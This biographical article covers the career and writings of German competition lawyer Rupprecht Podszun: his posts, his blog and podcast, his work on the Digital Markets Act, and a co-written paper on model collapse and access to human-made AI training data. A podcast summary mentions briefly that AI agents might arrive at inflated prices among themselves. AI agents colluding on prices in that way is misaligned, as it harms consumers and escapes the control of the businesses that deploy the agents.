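# Rupprecht Podszun: Career, Publications and Advisory Work of a German Competition Lawyer

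## How did Rupprecht Podszun become a competition law professor?

Rupprecht Podszun is a German legal scholar who specialises in competition law, known in the US as antitrust law. He has been a professor at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf (HHU) since October 1, 2016. His chair covers civil law and German and EU competition law, and he directs the Institute of Antitrust Law with Christian Kersting. He became dean of the law faculty on April 1, 2026. He also sits on the Monopolies Commission, an independent five-member body that advises the German government on competition, and is a substitute member of the commission that monitors concentration in the German media. In 2025 and 2026 he co-chaired an expert commission on competition and artificial intelligence at the economics ministry. His official CV, Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Prof. Dr. Rupprecht Podszun*, is the source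 for most of the dates below, though other records correct or complicate it in a few places.

### The law and the authorities

Competition law is meant to make companies compete for customers. It forbids cartels, in which rivals agree on prices or divide up markets, and it prohibits dominant companies from abusing their position, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. It also lets an authority block a merger if the merged company would hold too much power. In an interview from about 2019, Convoco's *European competition policy in the new digital world*, Podszun said, "Competition law is about taming the powerful." He also objected to the idea that a market without regulation is a free one, arguing that the strongest companies set the rules where there is no framework.

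In Germany, these rules are in the Act against Restraints of Competition, known by its German initials, GWB. Parliament revises it every few years in numbered amendments, and people in the field use the numbers to date events. The eighth amendment came in 2013 and the ninth in 2017. The Bundeskartellamt, or Federal Cartel Office, in Bonn enforces the act. Its website lists cartels, merger control, abusive practices, public procurement law and a competition register among its tasks.

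A large case at the Bundeskartellamt in Bonn can take years. Teams of lawyers and economists investigate, the agency decides, and the company can then go to court, where three judges review the decision before a higher court reviews theirs. In the Convoco interview, Podszun illustrated this process with the agency's case against Facebook over its handling of user data. By then, the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf had halted the agency's order in interim proceedings. He thought the agency and the judges were both doing their jobs properly. The agency was looking for new answers to concentrated digital markets, while the judges were checking whether its approach fitted existing doctrine and precedent, so the two can easily disagree in a novel case.

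The European Commission enforces a parallel set of EU rules, and its cases also take a long time. Its first Google case, about the company's shopping service, took seven years to investigate, which Podszun called an eternity in such markets. The EU later responded with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a regulation that sets conduct rules in advance for the largest digital platforms. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission designates because other businesses depend on their platforms to reach users. *Prof. Podszun*, a Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf notice about one of his appearances in parliament, gives Google and Apple as examples. Under the classic rules, an authority has to establish abuse case by case, whereas a gatekeeper's duties follow from its designation. Germany has a related rule, Section 19a GWB, which lets the Bundeskartellamt prohibit certain conduct by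 digital companies whose importance spans several markets.

### The German route to a chair

German lawyers qualify through two state examinations. They take the first at the end of university and the second after a practical clerkship of about two years, part of which many trainees spend abroad. Passing the second allows them to become judges or practising lawyers. Heidelberg University's *Curriculum Vitae* of another legal scholar shows a typical path, with studies in Munich and London from 2004 to 2010, a clerkship in Munich and New York until 2012, and then a doctorate, completed in 2017.

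Podszun took the traditional path to a professorship, apart from a period at a public authority. After the doctorate, a candidate normally completes the Habilitation, a post-doctoral qualification that usually requires a second major thesis. The candidate then needs a "call", a university's offer of a chair, which often means moving to another city. The *Tätigkeitsbericht 2008/2009* (2010) of the Max-Planck-Institut für Geistiges Eigentum, Wettbewerbs- und Steuerrecht in Munich, where Podszun was then working, reports that his colleague Alexander Peukert followed this order, completing his Habilitation in early 2008 and accepting a call to Frankfurt. There are exceptions, such as Nadine Klass, another colleague, who obtained a chair in Siegen in 2009 before finishing her Habilitation.

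### Studies and doctorate

Podszun studied and trained in Heidelberg, London (at King's College), Munich and Geneva. In an English-language CV, Podszun (2020) lists all four cities as the background to both state examinations, without distinguishing university study from clerkship. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's 2024 summary of his career names only Heidelberg, London and Munich as places of university study, so he probably did part of his clerkship in Geneva.

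Podszun received his doctorate from Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich in 2003. He wrote his thesis, on procedure in international competition cases, at the Max Planck institute in Munich that specialises in intellectual property and competition law. Stämpfli, a Bern publisher, published it the same year. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Rupprecht Podszun appointed to the German Monopolies Commission* (2024), his supervisor was Josef Drexl, who was later one of the institute's directors for many years.

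Podszun worked at the Bundeskartellamt between his two theses, after he had already been a doctoral student at a research institute. Nearly every short biography of him gets this order wrong. Tech Europe's *Rupprecht Podszun*, a speaker profile from 2026, says he worked there "before entering academia", and other profiles use almost the same words.

### Two years at the Bundeskartellamt

He worked in Bonn from 2005 to 2007 as what German civil servants call a *Referent*, translated as "officer" in the university's CV and "case handler" in his own. He dealt with several merger cases and took part in dawn raids, which are unannounced searches of company premises for evidence of a cartel.

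Podszun arrived at a busy time for German competition law. The GWB's seventh amendment dates from 2005, according to *Breaking the Habits*, Klees's account of German competition law after the reform. The amendment followed a 2002 EU regulation that reorganised the enforcement of European competition law and gave national authorities a larger role in it.

Podszun's published CVs don't list the cases he handled, but his early articles show what the Bundeskartellamt was working on. His *List of publications* (2023) has no entries between his 2003 thesis and several articles in 2007, most of them related to the agency's work. One discusses an agency decision on the book trade, and another its decisions on television. A third, written for the agency's fiftieth anniversary, considers the future of the principle of competition. He also wrote with Mark-Oliver Mackenrodt about the new competition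 laws of China and Indonesia, a subject closer to his doctorate.

Podszun has written repeatedly about one merger case from those years. In January 2006 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited the newspaper publisher Axel Springer from taking over the television group ProSiebenSat.1. He wrote a note in 2008 on a Munich court's ruling about the media regulators' role in the case, and another in 2011 on the Federal Court of Justice's judgment that the prohibition was lawful. In 2021 he wrote about the original decision. The media body in the Munich case was the commission on media concentration, which he joined as a substitute member in 2022. In Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Professor Podszun appointed to Media Commission*, he supported a reform of media concentration law and said he wanted to contribute his experience with competition law.

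### The Max Planck years and the Habilitation

In 2007 he returned to the institute in Munich as a senior research fellow, and he stayed until 2012. Most CVs call it the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, but it took that name only in January 2014, as it announced in *The Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property and Competition Law in Munich* (2013). According to the institute's own history, *The Institute*, it was the institute for Intellectual Property, Competition and Tax Law from 2002, and became the institute for Intellectual Property and Competition Law when the tax side split off in 2011.

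The renamings followed a change in the institute's work. It had been a place for lawyers, but during Podszun's time it began to bring in economists. A joint doctoral school opened in the autumn of 2008 with four students from law and four from economics, and a department for public finance followed in 2009. Reto Hilty, who directed the institute with Drexl, explained the reason in the foreword to the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2010/2011* of the Max-Planck-Institut für Immaterialgüter- und Wettbewerbsrecht. He wrote that hardly any other field of legal research rested so heavily on untested economic assumptions, and that legislators were relying on those assumptions when they intervened in competition. Podszun also took up the role of economics, editing a volume in 2011 with Drexl and the economist Wolfgang Kerber on the foundations and limits of the economic approach to competition policy.

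The institute's fellows also helped it advise on legislation. In 2008 Podszun joined Drexl and three colleagues in commenting on a European Commission white paper about damages actions, the lawsuits in which victims of a cartel claim compensation. The topic was close to that of his Habilitation thesis, on how civil courts shape the economic order, which he completed at LMU in 2012, again under Drexl. The book appeared in 2014 and won a prize for research on the social market economy. Podszun dates the prize to 2013 in his publication list and to 2014 in his CV.

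Sometime before 2013 he also advised competition authorities in eastern Europe on introducing European competition law. The evidence is a single sentence in *Professor Podszun stärkt wirtschaftsrechtliches Profil* (2013), the University of Bayreuth's press release on his appointment, which gives neither countries nor years. Romania was plausibly one of the countries. In 2009 he published a bilingual article in the Romanian competition authority's journal, explaining which abuses of dominance the European Commission meant to pursue first. Romania had joined the EU in 2007, and the legal scholar Oana Stefan, in an abstract posted by Sokol (2012), linked the vast majority of the country's later changes in competition and state aid law to EU requirements. But the article is weak evidence that he advised the Romanian authority, and he may have worked with other authorities.

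Germany still gives this kind of help. In June 2026 the Albanian Competition Authority (2026) reported on a partnership with the German government, supported by the Bundeskartellamt, to strengthen enforcement as Albania moves towards the EU.

### Bayreuth, 2012 to 2016

His first chair was at the University of Bayreuth in northern Bavaria. He began teaching there in October 2012, earlier than most of his CVs suggest, as a stand-in for the vacant chair. German universities commonly use stand-ins while they complete an appointment. He became professor on October 1, 2013, succeeding Ansgar Ohly, an intellectual property scholar. The chair covered civil law, intellectual property and business law, so he taught trade marks, copyright and patents alongside competition law and the law of unfair commercial practices.

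According to the University of Bayreuth, he studied how the law can accompany new ideas and business models, and how the legal order itself can stay open to them. He told the university that he wanted to train creative lawyers whom companies would not see as holding them back. He won teaching awards from the university and the state of Bavaria in 2015, and the Ars legendi faculty prize, a national award for law teaching, in 2016.

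In 2015 the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* also gave Podszun its Michael Althen Prize for cultural criticism for an essay about theatre in the courts. He had already written about a season at the Munich Kammerspiele theatre for a leading law journal in 2009, and he still lists legal questions relating to the theatre among his research interests.

### Düsseldorf and the visiting posts

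He moved to Düsseldorf on October 1, 2016. Unlike his chair in Bayreuth, the new one has competition law in its title. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf said he chose the university for its strength in the field, in particular the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics. In the same notice, the university described him as "returning" to Düsseldorf, which suggests an earlier post there. Neither the university's CV nor his own lists one, and the Bayreuth and Max Planck accounts of his career leave no gap for one. "Returning" is most likely a mistake in the English wording.

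In *Die 9. Novelle des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen (GWB)*, Podszun (2017) assessed the government's draft of the ninth amendment for a parliamentary hearing on January 23, 2017, less than four months after the move.

That same month he became a visiting scholar at the University of Cambridge's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law. His CV lists the visit as ending in March 2017, while Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Further activities* lists it as ending in May. He was a visiting professor at Aix-Marseille University in Aix-en-Provence in February and March 2022, and a Global Law Professor at KU Leuven in Belgium in March and April.

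His formal affiliation with the Max Planck institute also ended in 2022. He had been an affiliated research fellow there since 2013, through his years in Bayreuth and his first six in Düsseldorf. Several older profiles still list the affiliation as current, including EUI's *Rupprecht Podszun* and Competition Policy International's *Rupprecht Podszun*. The Düsseldorf page on his further activities does too, and calls the institute his "academic home institution".

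## What has he built in Düsseldorf, and what is the D'Kart blog?

Podszun's chair at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf is a team of researchers and doctoral students who follow developments in competition law. According to the university's *Welcome to the chair of Prof. Dr. Rupprecht Podszun!*, they also work on digital regulation, unfair commercial practices and parts of intellectual property law, and pay particular attention to the European Commission and the Bundeskartellamt. They have taken up data law and the "green transformation", asking what role the law should play as technology and climate change reshape markets. When he joined the Monopolies Commission in 2024, Podszun told the university that his team's question was always "what rules we need in order for the market economy to function".

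### The institute, teaching and the deanship

The Institute of Antitrust Law, also known in English as the Institute for Competition Law, brings together the chairs of Podszun and Christian Kersting. The law firm CMS, which has organised a conference with the institute, describes the institute's field as the European, German and international foundations of competition law, with a particular interest in economics. Competition lawyers need economists to work out, for example, whether a merger would raise prices. Düsseldorf has such economists at the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE), whose scientific advisory board Podszun joined in 2020.

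The institute has offered a public Thursday lecture series on competition law over Zoom. The institute also attracts doctoral students from other universities. Kümmel and Zwilling (2024), in *Conference Debriefing (43)*, report that students from across the German-speaking countries compared progress on their theses at the seventh open doctoral seminar in Düsseldorf. Podszun likes to call the city Germany's competition law capital. One of his researchers, Tristan Rohner, left in 2024 for a junior professorship at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg.

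Podszun received Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's teaching award in 2019 for a lecture called "Law 100 – Law and the Great Challenges of Today". He had already won three teaching prizes for his work in Bayreuth. The number is probably a play on "Law 101", the American nickname for a beginners' course, and the subtitle suggests that he started from current problems. He is now dean, and the university also lists him as a member of the faculty council and as the law faculty's evaluation officer.

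### D'Kart

Podszun edits D'Kart, the institute's blog on competition law. The name seems to join the D of Düsseldorf to the first syllable of *Kartellrecht*, and it sounds like Descartes. The blog was running by February 15, 2019, the date of a post that Podszun cites in *DMA AI IKK* (2024). In that post, the economists Massimo Motta, Martin Peitz and others argued that Europe needed more competition, not less. The Commission had just blocked a merger between the rail businesses of Siemens and Alstom, which angered French and German politicians.

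Two formats recur on the blog. "SSNIPpets" is Podszun's own news column, and its name is a pun on SSNIP, the competition law term for a "small but significant non-transitory increase in price". Authorities use this concept to define a market by asking whether a seller with no rivals could profitably raise its prices a little or would lose too many customers to other products. Podszun explains in *SSNIPpets (49)* (2024) that in the column's name the letters stand for "small but significant news information and pleasantries". The other format, "Conference Debriefing", reports on events in the field and had reached its 43rd instalment by late 2024.

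Posts appear in German, in English or in both. Many contributors are doctoral students, such as Alexander Kirk and Philipp Bongartz, who covered a Brussels conference in *Conference Debriefing (36)* (2023). Others are established scholars, such as the economist Haucap, who directs DICE and reported from a symposium in Innsbruck in 2023. In January 2026, Kreifels's *Competition Law in Conflict Cases 2025* reviewed recent German and European competition disputes. The business news site PYMNTS pointed its readers to both posts, so the blog has some reach outside Germany. Still, the posts are written for readers who already know the field, and Podszun passes on news of who is moving to which law firm or court.

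Some posts later become conventional scholarship. In April 2022 the blog published a plea for more transparency in the closed negotiations over EU laws. A chapter on the same subject followed in a book on German competition law reform edited by Kirk, Rohner and their colleague Philipp Offergeld, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Schriftenverzeichnis Mitarbeiter LS Podszun* (2023). Since 2023 the blog has also published its articles as the *D'Kart Journal*. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *D'Kart Journal* explains that this is because page numbers make the articles easier to cite and the university library keeps them permanently available.

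Podszun's post of March 31, 2024, *DMA AI IKK*, illustrates his style. The title names three subjects, the last being the Bundeskartellamt's international conference in Berlin. He begins with a dated list of events from the first weeks after gatekeepers' duties under the DMA took effect on March 7. The Commission held workshops where other companies could question the gatekeepers, and on March 25, a day without a workshop, it opened its first investigations, against Alphabet, Apple and Meta. To show how busy the Commission had been, he jokingly compares that day to the free day between papers in the German state examinations, when candidates are too nervous to sleep. He thought the Commission was right to "play hardball". Some people had expected a cosy "regulatory dialogue" with the companies, but legislators had deliberately deleted that phrase.

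He also argues that lawyers should interpret the DMA like any other statute, because its duties are concrete and detailed. The EU's general ban on abusing a dominant position is vague, and competition lawyers have become used to interpreting it through economics. He still sees work for economists in developing indicators and benchmarks, because the DMA requires gatekeepers to show that their measures are effective. Critics had complained that companies still had no clear sense of their obligations, though the rules were meant to be a plain list of dos and don'ts. Podszun replied that the law against murder has existed for ages, and some people still don't seem to have a clear sense of that obligation either. His reply doesn't really address the possibility that parts of the DMA are unclear. In the same post, he reports that the president of the EU's General Court had found a "lack of precision"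 in one of its provisions, though he wasn't sure whether the judge meant the law or a company's submission.

About halfway through, Podszun turned to AI. He had Microsoft's Copilot write a paragraph on whether the DMA covers AI, and judged it "a bit dull, but well summarised". He hoped it did not infringe the copyright of the researchers who had written a paper on the question. He also mocked the German justice ministry for publicising a Google executive's call for "dialogue and partnership" on copyright and AI. He noted that German courts are often harsh on small infringers, and said he looked forward to a new "benefit of mankind" defence.

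His conference reports often take the form of an interview, as in his 2023 report on the annual meeting of the International Competition Network, the forum for the world's competition authorities. In *Conference Debriefing (38)* (2023), on a gathering of professors at the Bundeskartellamt, a second voice interrupts and objects, which lets him explain a technical dispute quickly. He says there that the Commission's 2009 paper on its priorities in abuse cases, which he had once explained to Romanian readers, was a set of guidelines "in disguise". The interview form is less suited to reporting on his own work. In a 2024 D'Kart interview about a conference of the society he chaired, the questions are teasing, but no outsider presses him.

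### The podcast with Justus Haucap

Podszun and Haucap have presented the podcast "Bei Anruf Wettbewerb" since about early 2021. The university translates the title as "When Competition Calls", but it also resembles *Bei Anruf Mord*, the German title of Hitchcock's *Dial M for Murder*. The two professors talk by phone every fortnight about current cases. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Bei Anruf Wettbewerb erste Folge 2022 mit Andreas Mundt* (2022), they opened their second year with Andreas Mundt, the president of the Bundeskartellamt. The podcast data company Rephonic lists 120 episodes on its page *Bei Anruf Wettbewerb*, the latest on the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics.

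The episode notes for Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's podcast *Bei Anruf Wettbewerb* show the range of its subjects in early 2026. In February the two hosts discussed a reform of newspaper distribution, the insolvency of Deutsche Post's largest private rival in letters, and a consultancy's report on merger control that the mobile phone industry had commissioned. They sided with the economist Tommaso Valletti, who had attacked the report. In March they interviewed Katrin Roesen, who leads the Bundeskartellamt's special unit for fighting cartels. She explained how her teams prepare dawn raids and how they secure evidence when suspects work from home. They also discussed what competition law should do if AI agents arrive at inflated prices among themselves.

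Later that month they turned to petrol prices, which politicians in Berlin wanted to bring down with competition law. One proposal would let petrol stations raise prices only once a day. Haucap was sceptical, because Austria had tried it without a demonstrable benefit. The two had more hope for proposals that might ease competition problems among refineries and wholesalers, but they warned listeners not to expect too much.

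### Two journals

Since 2016, Podszun has also co-edited *Wirtschaft und Wettbewerb* ("Economy and Competition"), the oldest competition law journal in the German-speaking countries. He is responsible for its section on cases.

He co-founded the other, the *Journal of European Consumer and Market Law*, in 2012 with colleagues from across Europe, before his move to Düsseldorf. C.H. Beck, Nomos and Wolters Kluwer publish it jointly. It covers European private law, especially consumer law, and has a peer-reviewed section. In Germany, consumer law and competition law are separate fields with different enforcers, and Podszun would like to bring them closer together. In his March 2024 post, he wrote that new powers for the Bundeskartellamt against unfair commercial practices were the most needed of the reforms then under discussion in Berlin.

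### President of ASCOLA

The Academic Society for Competition Law (ASCOLA) is the leading international association of researchers in the field. Podszun joined its leadership in 2011, became vice-president in 2019 and was president from 2023 to 2025. He also helped organise its annual conferences in 2020 and 2021.

His fullest account of the presidency is the D'Kart interview *Conference Debriefing (42)* (2024), about that year's annual conference in Würzburg. More than 150 scholars attended, and speakers presented 72 of roughly 150 submitted papers. The organisers added a workshop for doctoral students and a slot for unfinished ideas. ASCOLA also introduced guiding principles on diversity, inclusion and safety at its events, after women in the field spoke out in a journal editorial. The programme now named people whom participants could contact about harassment or discrimination. Podszun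 called these "very basic procedures".

The conference also touched on who pays for research. Mundt said that work by the economists David Evans and Richard Schmalensee had strongly influenced the design of Section 19a GWB. Podszun remarked that both had been on the payroll of big technology companies. ASCOLA requires its members to disclose their funding, but neither economist was a member. The example is awkward for critics of industry money, since Section 19a restrains those same companies. Podszun also asked everyone who favoured breaking up Alphabet, Google's parent company, to stand. Perhaps a third did, including Mundt.

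Podszun was struck that big technology companies dominated the programme so little. He was also struck by a remark from his former co-editor, the economist Wolfgang Kerber, that lawyers were doing legal reasoning again after years of analysing economic effects. Podszun agreed, and had called for much the same in his post on the DMA that spring.

### Comparing the new digital rules

His largest recent research project is "Shaping Competition in the Digital Age" (SCiDA). It compares the DMA, Section 19a GWB and the UK's new regime for digital markets, which pursue similar goals in different ways. The German research foundation DFG and the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council fund it for three years. Podszun leads the German side, and Oles Andriychuk leads the British side, first from Newcastle and since 2024 from Exeter. *Scida* is Latin for a strip of papyrus. Heinrich Heine University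 Düsseldorf's *SCiDA* explains that the team adds one case to another as papyrus makers joined strips into a sheet.

The project asks how the rules work in practice, which of them prove effective, and what a future framework should contain. DFG's *Shaping Competition in the Digital Age (SCiDA)* lists three planned products: a public database of digital regulation in the three jurisdictions, contributions to official consultations and reviews, and a handbook of best practices. The database came first in the team's plans, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Welcome to the SCiDA Project!*

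SCiDA began before the 2025–2027 dates given on Podszun's official profile. The DFG gives 2023 as the start, and the project had its own blog by March 2024. In two of the first posts, the Düsseldorf researchers Sarah Hinck and Jasper van den Boom reported on the Commission's DMA workshops and classified the ways gatekeepers might fail to comply. Van den Boom also presented a paper in Würzburg on ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a gatekeeper. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's list of *Project-related publications* is a less reliable guide to results because it includes articles by Andriychuk from 2021 and 2022, before the project started. The early output is mostly commentary on how the DMA is working, and the comparison between the three systems will depend on the database and the handbook.

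## What has he argued in his main publications?

In his larger works, Podszun repeatedly argues that a rule against powerful companies does little unless somebody has the will, the money and the evidence to enforce it. He first examined this problem for competition authorities working across borders, then for civil courts, and later for the rules on digital platforms and the data that companies use to train AI.

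### Authorities and courts

His 2003 doctoral thesis, *Internationales Kartellverfahrensrecht* ("International Antitrust Procedure"), deals with cross-border cases. A cartel can raise prices in many countries at once, but an authority can normally investigate only in its own country, so authorities have to settle who investigates and what they may tell each other. Podszun returned to the subject in 2008 in a 70-page handbook contribution, partly written with John Parisi, on cooperation between pairs of authorities.

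In his second thesis, *Wirtschaftsordnung durch Zivilgerichte* (translated by the publisher as "Civil Courts and The Economic Order"), Podszun (2014) asks how civil courts resolve new economic conflicts, what makes a court decision good, and how procedure should work so that companies and consumers can enforce their claims. The idea came from a friend's remark, which he recalls in the preface. While Podszun was still at the Bundeskartellamt, the friend, an in-house lawyer at a former monopoly in Bonn, told him that the company was always pleased when a dispute went to the civil courts, because private claimants were easier to fend off than regulators or competition authorities. This troubled Podszun because more and more conflicts were moving into private law.

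He first explains why civil judges have become more important. Germany had opened its post, telephone and energy markets, and the state now guaranteed these services instead of providing them itself. Regulators handle some of the resulting problems, and the rest reach the civil courts as ordinary disputes over contracts, trade marks or unfair business practices. Podszun spends almost twenty pages on the motorway toll, which the government handed to a private company, Toll Collect. The project led to claims for damages, questions about the company's standard terms and uncertainty over which branch of the courts had jurisdiction. Private law was also taking on public aims, and his example is Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, which forbids discrimination.

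He drew his method from evolutionary economics, which assumes that nobody in a market knows enough to plan the best outcome. Companies try things out, and competition selects among them. The economist Friedrich Hayek called competition a discovery procedure, and Podszun applies the phrase to judging. A court facing a new business model also has limited knowledge, so it tries an argument on the facts in front of it, and other courts follow the argument or drop it. He therefore studies how a whole line of cases developed, whereas German lawyers more often ask whether a single judgment was correct.

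Podszun proposes four grounds on which a civil judgment can be legitimate. Two concern its function, which is to resolve the conflict between the parties and help keep the peace in society. The other two concern its content, which should follow the guiding principles of the law that applies to the parties, and should fit and develop the legal system as a whole. A judgment can do well on one ground and badly on another. For example, a quick ruling on a gas bill may satisfy the customer who sued but leave every other customer unsure about their own bill.

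He then applies the scheme to three conflicts from deregulated industries, which take up more than a third of the text:

- New telephone companies sold cheap calls through dialling prefixes, and courts had to judge the business model under the law of unfair commercial practices.
- The postal market opened, and courts had to decide who could use the word "Post" as a trade mark.
- Gas customers challenged their suppliers' prices, and judges had to decide how far they could review a price in a contract between such unequal parties.

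In each case, a civil court was shaping a market, whether or not the judges saw it that way. A ruling on the word "Post", for example, affects what a new letter company can call itself, and so how easily customers will find it.

Podszun ends by arguing for private enforcement, provided that procedure improves. He develops two models for reform, a fast track and a procedure built on model cases. He offers both in response to his friend's remark. A new rival often can't wait years for a judgment, as a former monopolist can, and a single household has little reason to sue over a modest gas bill.

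The weakest part of the design is probably the choice of cases. All three come from industries with a former monopoly, where the imbalance between the parties is unusually large, so they are weaker evidence about civil courts in ordinary markets. Podszun also chose the four criteria himself, and a reader who cares most about legal certainty might grade the same judgments differently.

Four German law journals reviewed the book in 2016 and 2017, including the leading one on civil procedure. Florian Möslein, one of the reviewers, later edited a volume on rule-making in private law, and Podszun wrote a chapter for it on rule-making by courts as an evolutionary process. Podszun also applied the idea to competition law in a 2018 chapter calling for an "open and evolutionary" way to define markets and a 2020 article on reforming the EU's enforcement rules. He wrote several pieces with Tristan Rohner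 on strengthening the state courts for business disputes.

His Habilitation won the *Forschungspreis Soziale Marktwirtschaft* from the Bavarian business association and the Roman Herzog Institute. His own records give both 2013 and 2014 as the date of the prize. The book's preface, dated January 2014, thanks a fund for helping with the printing costs but doesn't mention a prize, which slightly favours 2014. However, he may have won it in 2013 for the unpublished manuscript.

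### Rules for digital platforms

In 2020 Podszun wrote an expert report on whether online platforms and other digital companies need stronger regulation. He wrote it for the German Jurists' Day (*Deutscher Juristentag*), a large meeting where judges, practitioners and academics debate legal reforms. The organisers commission a report on each topic beforehand, and participants vote on recommendations at the end.

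The meeting was postponed because of the pandemic and moved from Hamburg in 2020 to Bonn in 2022. By then, Section 19a GWB had come into force in 2021 and the EU had agreed on the DMA in 2022, so legislators had already answered yes to the question in the title. Podszun published a supplementary report in 2022 and a short version in a supplement to the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, Germany's most widely read law journal.

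In 2020, Podszun and Philip Marsden wrote *Restoring Balance to Digital Competition*, a study subtitled "Sensible Rules, Effective Enforcement". He published an article in 2021 on strengthening the rights of private parties in the draft DMA. In another article that year, he considered whether gatekeepers should be allowed to combine data. A company that runs both a social network and a messaging service can combine their data to build fuller user profiles than a rival with only one of these services, so limiting this practice protects competition as well as privacy.

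The ban on combining data without the user's consent became Article 5(2) of the final regulation. Podszun explains that article himself in the commentary on the DMA that he edited for the publisher Nomos, which appeared in German in 2023 and in English in 2024. A German legal commentary explains a statute phrase by phrase, article by article, and notes where experts disagree. Lawyers and judges use it as a reference. Most commentaries summarize decades of judgments, but there were almost no judgments on the DMA yet, so the contributors were proposing interpretations to the courts before any case arrived.

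Apart from the introduction and a few duties in Article 5, Podszun covered mainly procedure. He wrote on Articles 20 to 26, which deal with opening proceedings, requests for information, inspections, interim measures and commitments, and on Article 29, which deals with decisions that a gatekeeper has broken the rules. Under Article 29, the European Commission should aim to reach a decision within twelve months. The first case on combining data, against Meta, took thirteen months and ended in April 2025, when the Commission found that Meta had not complied. Two cases against Alphabet that opened on the same day in March 2024 were still running two years later. These dates come from *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026), the final report of the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, the AI commission that Podszun co-chaired. He and three colleagues wrote the report's long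 academic part, for which they alone are responsible.

In the same pages they return to private enforcement. The European Commission is the only public authority that can enforce the DMA, and they object that it is a political body with limited staff, exposed to pressure from Washington. Private lawsuits or independent national enforcement could make up for this. They also say that the Commission's case handlers face huge teams from the gatekeepers with almost unlimited resources. That is surely true, but a small app developer would face the same teams in a civil court, and Podszun had identified the weakness of private claimants in 2014.

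*The Effective Use of Economics in the EU Digital Markets Act* deals with another part of enforcement. Podszun wrote it with eight co-authors, including the economists Amelia Fletcher, Jacques Crémer, Monika Schnitzer and Fiona Scott Morton. It appeared as a Yale discussion paper in August 2023 and won a 2025 Antitrust Writing Award. Nearly the same group had already published an article on the institutions that would enforce the regulation.

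The DMA takes away economists' usual job in abuse cases, where each side hires them to argue about whether the company's conduct harmed competition. In a blog post of March 2024, Podszun proposed that they instead judge whether a gatekeeper's changes work, for instance whether users choose another browser when they see a choice screen. He is much less keen on the studies that companies commission for their defence. In the 2026 report, he and his colleagues argue that the Commission can't do in twelve months what it once did in seven years, so it should be free to refuse some evidence, including reports from economic consultancies. That would speed up cases, but he openly accepts that some decisions would rest on less evidence, and he wants the courts to lower their expectations to match.

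### Human-made data for AI

Podszun worked on access to data before he wrote about AI training. His 2021 and 2023 books cover the skilled trades in the digital economy, where a heating engineer, for example, may need data from a connected boiler that only the manufacturer can read. He later co-wrote a paper on access to data for AI training, whose title begins *Legal Aspects of Access to Human-Generated Data*. His co-authors were John Burden, Maurice Chiodo, Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, Dennis Müller at Cologne, and Lisa Markschies and Herbert Zech in Berlin. Landymore's *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet* dates the paper to 2024. The group later published a condensed version with the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*.

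Developers collect training data by copying large parts of the internet, and since 2022 more and more of that material has come from AI. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, calls this contamination because methods for finding and removing AI-generated material don't work very well. A model trained on other models' output may get worse, an effect known as model collapse.

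They explain the effect with an example about hats. Suppose 99% of people wear blue hats and 1% wear red ones, and a model learns from a random sample of twenty people. The chance that all twenty wear blue is about 82%. A model trained on an all-blue sample produces no text about red hats, and its output goes back onto the internet. If the share of red hats in the next round falls to 0.5%, the chance of missing them rises to about 90%. After enough rounds, red hats disappear from the data. The decline is gradual, and developers may not notice it.

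Competition law is relevant because the damage is uneven. Companies that collected data before 2022 have clean stocks, and newcomers can no longer gather the same material. The paper compares these stocks to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945, which makers of sensitive instruments still seek out because it contains so little radioactivity. Platforms for email, messaging, or picture and video storage are especially well placed because much of their data was never public.

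Human feedback gives established companies a second advantage. After the main training, people rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to make it more helpful and less offensive. A newcomer has to pay for most of this work, while a service with millions of users can ask them which of two answers they prefer. Without users, the newcomer can't get the feedback it needs to build a model good enough to attract them. Burden and colleagues think money alone may not overcome these advantages.

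They concede that existing law would help little. EU law forbids some restrictive contracts, such as a deal that stops a data owner from licensing to anyone else, and an authority can make access to data a condition for approving a merger. Both tools are fairly easy to use, but most cases involve neither a contract nor a merger. In those cases, the newcomer would have to rely on the ban on abuse of dominance in Article 102 of the EU treaty. It would have to show that the company is dominant, is blocking others from the data and has no good reason to refuse. The company can defend its refusal by citing copyright, trade secrets or its users' privacy. Even if the newcomer wins, it may still be unsettled what access means. It could be a copy of the data, a technical interface, or permission to train a model on data that never leaves the owner.

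Germany added a rule on access to data, Section 20(1a) GWB, in 2021, but it hasn't yet proved effective. Burden and colleagues suspect this is because the potential claimants, young AI companies, depend on venture capital, and few investors want to fund years of litigation against a technology giant. It is easier for these companies to join the giant's ecosystem. The Bonn lawyer had described much the same imbalance about two decades earlier.

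The authors therefore look beyond competition law. Holders of large clean datasets would have to share them for reasonable payment, much as owners of patents essential to a technical standard license them on fair terms. A trusted institution could store material from before 2022 and add whatever it can verify. Large AI services might have to let competitors offer their own models on the same platform, so that newcomers can gather feedback too. The authors acknowledge that a central store of human-made data would be a privacy risk and a target for hackers, and that its keeper would have to stay trustworthy for decades.

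They concede that material from 2024 may still be clean enough for training. If so, companies that collected texts early have a smaller advantage than the comparison with steel suggests. Old steel also stays useful, whereas a collection of texts from 2021 contains nothing about later years.

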